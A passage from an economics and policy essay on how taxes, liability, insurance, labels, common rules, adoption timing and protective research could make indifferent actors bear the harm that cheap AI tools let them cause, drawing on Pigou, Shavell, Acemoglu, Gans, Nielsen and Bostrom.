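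The number of actors matters in both the unilateralist's curse and the vulnerable world hypothesis, but they describe different dangers. The curse arises when people who want the same thing make errors of judgement, and it applies to minor harms as well as catastrophes. These people can largely avoid it by agreeing to act only when most of them think it wise. Such an agreement would not stop someone who wanted to use an easily made nuclear weapon, because that person already understands the harm it would cause.

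Deferring to the majority can also keep a useful treatment unpublished if four of the five teams are too cautious. The case for deferring is therefore strongest when an action is hard to reverse and any one actor can decide for everybody.

### Getting the tools to careful institutions in time

Much of the care a society takes comes from public agencies, such as those that inspect cars, test chemicals and investigate fraud. These agencies can use the same AI tools as the companies they supervise, but they benefit only once they adopt them. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, found that the US federal government was falling behind. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and public employees reported using AI less than most Americans did.

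Adoption was also uneven. The Department of Defense held 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that protect the public were probably even further behind. They had started to catch up, disclosing more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023. All these figures are at least a year and a half old, and much may have changed since.

Forethought attributes the delay to a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems and strict legal requirements. Officials also stand to lose much more from a failed experiment than they gain from a successful one. Some of these obstacles reflect reasonable caution. An agency should check a new system before trusting it with people's tax or medical records, while a fraudster can use the same system immediately.

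If AI capability doubles every year, an agency that stays two years behind the companies it supervises will always have a quarter of their capability. As with Toyama's two fundraisers, the gap grows but the ratio stays the same. So whether supervision gets worse depends partly on whether the delay lengthens. Forethought expects the gap to widen, because early users gain money and experience that help them adopt the next generation of tools.

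Timing also matters in public debate. In a separate essay on how AI affects what people believe, Forethought argues that it could help readers trace the source of a claim or help propagandists flood them with convincing falsehoods. Institutions adapt to new methods of deception at human speed, so the outcome may depend on which tools people build first and who adopts them.

An agency can still adopt AI too quickly. A badly tested system could expose private records or make serious mistakes, and an agency that depends on AI companies for its tools may find it harder to supervise those companies. But Forethought argues that waiting has a similar danger, because a crisis may later force the government to automate in a hurry. Agencies would then have less time for testing and less expertise of their own, while the systems would be more powerful and the government would have less bargaining power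 over the companies selling them.

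## What would make indifferent actors bear the harm they cause?

Better tools help a public agency detect harm, but the agency also needs the power to stop the harm or make somebody pay for it. Taxes, lawsuits, product labels, common rules and research funding can all reduce the advantage of indifferent actors. They weaken different premises of the argument and fail in different circumstances.

### Charging for the harm

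In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a tax can correct a market in which some of an activity's costs, such as the damage from factory smoke, fall on outsiders. In the earlier example, a tool made production ten times cheaper without reducing the harm per unit. Each unit then cost 1 to make and did 2 worth of harm, so the careful actor counted a cost of 3 and the indifferent actor counted only 1. If a government taxes both of them 2 per unit, the indifferent actor's cost rises to 3. The careful actor's cost stays at 3, provided it treats the tax as payment for the harm it was already counting. The indifferent actor then has no advantage, so premise 3 fails.

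The tax doesn't have to be exactly right to help. A charge of 1 per unit would still cut the indifferent actor's output from 9 times the careful actor's to 2.25 times.

A tax also weakens premise 2, because an indifferent buyer who pays a tax of 2 per unit of pollution will pay almost that much for a way to avoid it. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) argues that too much research goes into harmful technologies, such as those that burn fossil fuels, when the damage has no market price. Officials can correct this if they can measure the damage, without having to guess which inventions will succeed.

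The tax reduces the scale effect but doesn't remove it. If customers respond to lower prices as they did in the original example, the indifferent actor's output grows about 11-fold after the tool arrives, compared with 100-fold without the tax. Harm grows by the same factor unless somebody finds a cleaner method. Economists would usually accept this growth because buyers value each extra unit at more than its full cost, including the harm. The people harmed may disagree, especially since they don't automatically receive the tax revenue, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

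Putting a price on the harm can be very difficult. The US government's estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions was about $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump and more than $200 under President Biden (Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). If the highest figure is right, a tax based on the lowest would cover less than a twentieth of the damage.

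### Proposals to tax AI

American politicians have recently proposed many taxes on AI, but most would do little to reward companies for taking care to avoid harm. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, layoffs and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, among other options. Some of these would charge companies for costs they impose on their neighbours, while others are meant to raise revenue or limit the power of large companies. One bill, for example, would tax tokens and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public investment fund.

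Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complained that the debate had jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what they wanted to achieve. The design of a tax depends heavily on its aim. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, found that the best time to start taxing AI is when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual ones. That rule may be good for protecting workers, but it doesn't take into account how careful an AI company is.

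A tax on tokens could even make it more expensive to be careful. Suppose a developer uses a million tokens to write a program and another million to check it. This developer would pay twice as much tax as one who published the program unchecked. A tax credit for checking would solve the problem only if officials could tell a serious check from a superficial one.

Taxes on electricity are closer to Pigou's idea. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen think is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Utilities already measure that use, and it can impose costs on other people. In Ohio, a utility told households in 2025 to expect their bills to rise by $27, partly because of demand from data centres. But an electricity tax covers only harm connected with electricity, so a company would pay the same tax on the power used for a fraudster's messages as on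 the power used for a medical study.

Nielsen considered a broader tax on the danger from AI and found it much harder to design than a carbon tax. Many or most uses of AI do no harm, so the tax would make harmless users pay for damage done by others. A system that seems safe may also have dangerous abilities that nobody has discovered. Nielsen therefore suggested starting with narrow taxes, such as one on security vulnerabilities. A software company that paid for every serious flaw in its products would have a good reason to look for flaws before release. It would also have a reason to hide any it found later, so the tax would work best if outsiders could find them too.

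### Liability and firms that cannot pay

Liability law makes a firm pay after the harm has happened, so nobody has to estimate the damage in advance. But the threat works only if the firm can afford to pay. A firm with $10 million in assets that causes $100 million of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

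Suppose a safeguard costs $500,000 and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 2 to 1 per cent. It prevents $1 million of expected harm, twice what it costs. But a firm with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $100,000, and an indifferent firm won't buy it. An indifferent firm with $100 million in assets would buy it, because it would have to pay for the whole accident.

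Amplification can make this problem worse. If a firm worth $10 million could do at most $10 million of harm, it could pay for all of it. If a new tool lets the same firm do $100 million of harm without making it richer, the firm can pay for only a tenth. Cheap, powerful tools therefore make liability a weaker deterrent for small firms, even if the law stays the same.

Compulsory insurance can help. If an insurer has to cover the full $100 million, the safeguard would cut its expected claims by $1 million, so it could offer the firm a discount larger than the safeguard's cost. The insurer must be able to check whether the firm uses the safeguard, and it must have enough money to pay claims, which no insurer would after a disaster that destroyed the economy.

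Lawsuits also work poorly when harm is spread across many people. If a firm costs a million people $5 each, it does $5 million of damage, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $5. Class actions can combine such claims, but the victims still have to discover who harmed them. If they find out only one time in five, a court would have to award five times the damage to give an indifferent firm the right incentive, and a small firm is even less likely to be able to pay that much.

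Delay weakens the threat further, as it did for DuPont, because a penalty decades away costs a firm much less in today's money. Taxing the pollution as it happened would have avoided the problem, but only if the government had known about the PFOA.

### When customers can reward care

Disclosure rules and labels can help careful firms keep their customers. In Baland and Ferroni's model, where customers see only an industry's average conduct, a trusted label would let a careful firm earn the full reward for its own improvements.

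That reward may have to be large. In the earlier example, the careful product cost about 1.2 times as much as its rival before the tool arrived and three times as much afterwards. The difference is still only 2 per unit, and customers have saved far more than that since the tool arrived. Some will be happy to pay it, but others will notice only that the rival's product is a third of the price.

Labels also work badly if customers don't care who gets hurt. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when the danger is immediate and easy to see, and falls on the customer. Airline passengers, for example, didn't need to be persuaded to care about crashes. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after three of the planes crashed in its first year. Other manufacturers studied the crashes and built much safer aircraft.

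Refrigerators show how this process can fail. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These were safer for the families who bought the refrigerators but damaged the ozone layer. A label that covered only safety in the kitchen would have steered customers towards the more harmful product.

Nielsen expects AI companies to behave similarly. They work hard to make their models helpful and inoffensive because customers want this, but they have little commercial reason to prevent harm that customers never see. Nielsen predicts that the fastest-growing companies will come to dominate, and that they will support safety work when it helps them grow and suppress it when it doesn't. This resembles premise 4, though a company with a valuable reputation may look further ahead than Nielsen expects. Publishing the results of safety tests would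 help customers who want a careful company. It would do much less for the victims of a scam written with a chatbot, because the scammer is the customer.

### Common rules and established companies

A rule that applies to every firm weakens premise 4, because a careful firm no longer has to worry that a rival will save money by skipping the same precaution. The Montreal Protocol did this for makers of CFCs, and in Gan's model a common speed limit greatly reduces the danger from racing AI labs. The White House Accord, however, leaves each company free to set its own pace.

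A rule can suit some firms much better than others. Suppose it requires every company to complete a safety study that costs $2 million. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion, but 40 per cent for one with sales of $5 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if the study prevented no harm, because it would keep out small rivals, including some whose products might have done less harm.

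Exempting small companies would remove this barrier, but small companies are the least able to pay for the harm they cause. It therefore seems better to base exemptions on how dangerous the activity is than on company size. A government could also pay for studies that many companies need. Taxes may be easier on small companies than detailed rules. Faivre and Cen argue that even small companies can often pay a new tax without hiring extra compliance staff.

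A company may treat a tax on the harm it causes as a fee and carry on as long as it makes a profit. That is acceptable if the tax covers the harm, but no payment could make up for the end of civilisation. Nielsen concludes that the right tax on an AI able to wipe out humanity would be essentially unlimited, which amounts to a ban.

### Waiting to learn about the danger

Nobody can set the right tax or rule for an undiscovered harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Slower adoption limits the scale effect, because fewer industries will depend on the technology if a disaster happens.

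In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology will prove disastrous. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and each industry that has adopted the technology has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to give it up. If no disaster has happened after 20 years, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The industries where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt first, and the most dangerous ones last.

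Firms adopt a technology too early because they count only part of the damage it could cause. Suppose a disaster in one industry would cause damage worth four times the industry's output, but its firms count only half of that. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that the industry should wait about 40 years before adopting a technology that improves by 2.6 per cent a year. Its firms would adopt it after about 29 years.

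Surprisingly, faster growth in a new technology can justify slower adoption. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, but almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 per cent. The formula implies that the first industries should adopt the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the dangerous ones should wait longer.

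The reason is that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. At the example's discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that starts at $1 million a year and grows by 2.6 per cent a year is equivalent to losing about $71 million today. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the figure is $500 million. But if society waits another year, it loses only one year of extra output and still gets the much larger gains that come later. The effect is so strong partly because 3.8 per cent is close to the discount rate, so the 60 years shouldn't be taken as a forecast for AI.

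A different tax for each industry could correct the timing of adoption, but the government would need to know a great deal about the damage in each one. A single tax would delay adoption everywhere without changing which industries go first. This limitation is serious if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date while letting the others adopt it freely. Combining this restriction with a single tax generally works better than using either alone.

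Their model assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that people discover many harms only by using a technology. In that case, delaying adoption can prevent people from learning about those harms.

Whether full use of a risky technology is worthwhile can depend on whether people can abandon it later. Suppose that using a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it also does 4 worth of harm in each. Full use in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but reveals whether the technology is harmful. If people can then abandon a harmful technology, the second period has a 70 per cent chance of bringing another 1 and otherwise adds no loss. Even if they value the second period 10 per cent less than the first,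 full use gains 0.43 on average over both periods, compared with a loss of 0.38 if they can't abandon the technology.

The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Gans accepts that irreversible harm is a reason for caution, and Acemoglu and Lensman mention trials in a few industries as a subject for further research. Fast adoption makes most sense for a product that its maker can withdraw and whose faults soon become obvious. But people learn little from using a product unless somebody looks for the harm. DuPont released PFOA for more than half a century before an independent study connected it to disease.

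### Developing protective technologies first

Governments can also change which technologies arrive first. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing the spread of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. This responds directly to premise 2 because it aims to make taking care easier at least as fast as the harmful activity becomes easier.

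In the earlier example, suppose public research reduced the cost of preventing the harm from 2 per unit to 0.2. The careful actor's cost would fall from 3 to 1.2, compared with 1 for the indifferent actor. The indifferent actor still wouldn't pay the extra 0.2 voluntarily, but a tax slightly above that would be enough to make it prevent the harm. The government would no longer need an accurate estimate of the harm, as long as it knew the harm exceeded 0.2 per unit.

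It can be hard to predict which technologies will protect people. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that a missile shield, which seems purely defensive, may make a country more willing to attack because it no longer fears retaliation. Thoughtful people also disagree about brain-computer interfaces, which might help people keep up with advanced AI or give companies and governments a way to control their users. Even Bostrom's original list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Bostrom thought superintelligence could help the world survive dangerous nanotechnology, but Nielsen doubts that many people would include it now.

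These examples count against confident long-range plans more than against the whole idea. Fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft fairly clearly reduce risk, and Nielsen suggests that independent experts should regularly reassess the less certain cases. A funder can also prefer work that is hard to misuse. For example, a proof that a program won't crash helps an attacker much less than a list of its unfixed flaws.

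Slowing dangerous technologies is harder than funding protective ones. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, and warned that a single breach of a ban could cause a disaster. Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive, since imperfect barriers can still be useful, like a front-door lock that a determined burglar can break. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) also warns that if only the more reflective people hold back, the less careful may be more likely to win the race.

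### Harm abroad and harm on purpose

All these remedies are weaker when the harm crosses a border. Suppose only 5 per cent of the harm from a factory falls on people in its own country. A government that cares only about its own citizens would set the tax at 0.1 per unit instead of 2, which is little better than no tax. If it charged the full 2, the factory might move abroad. A matching charge on imports would protect careful firms in the home market, but not when they sell to other countries. AI companies can also move much of their computing to places with lower taxes and still serve the same customers over the internet.

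Malicious actors are even harder to influence with prices. A tax of a few cents on a chatbot's messages won't stop a fraudster who expects to steal $1,000. Cyrus McCormick II was willing to lose money to break a union, so a moderate tax on the moulding machines might not have changed his decision. A lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to die in an attack.

Prices and rules can still influence the companies that supply dangerous tools. For example, firms that make DNA to order could unknowingly help somebody build a deadly virus. Nielsen reports that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, make about 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. They have voluntarily agreed to screen their customers and the DNA sequences they order, though Nielsen warns that this screening is easy to evade.

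Screening DNA orders costs money, so a supplier outside the group can undercut the members and sell to customers they would refuse. That supplier is indifferent, even if some of its customers are malicious. A law that required every supplier to screen its orders would remove the cost advantage, and liability could make a wealthy supplier screen carefully. Neither measure would stop someone who could make the DNA at home.
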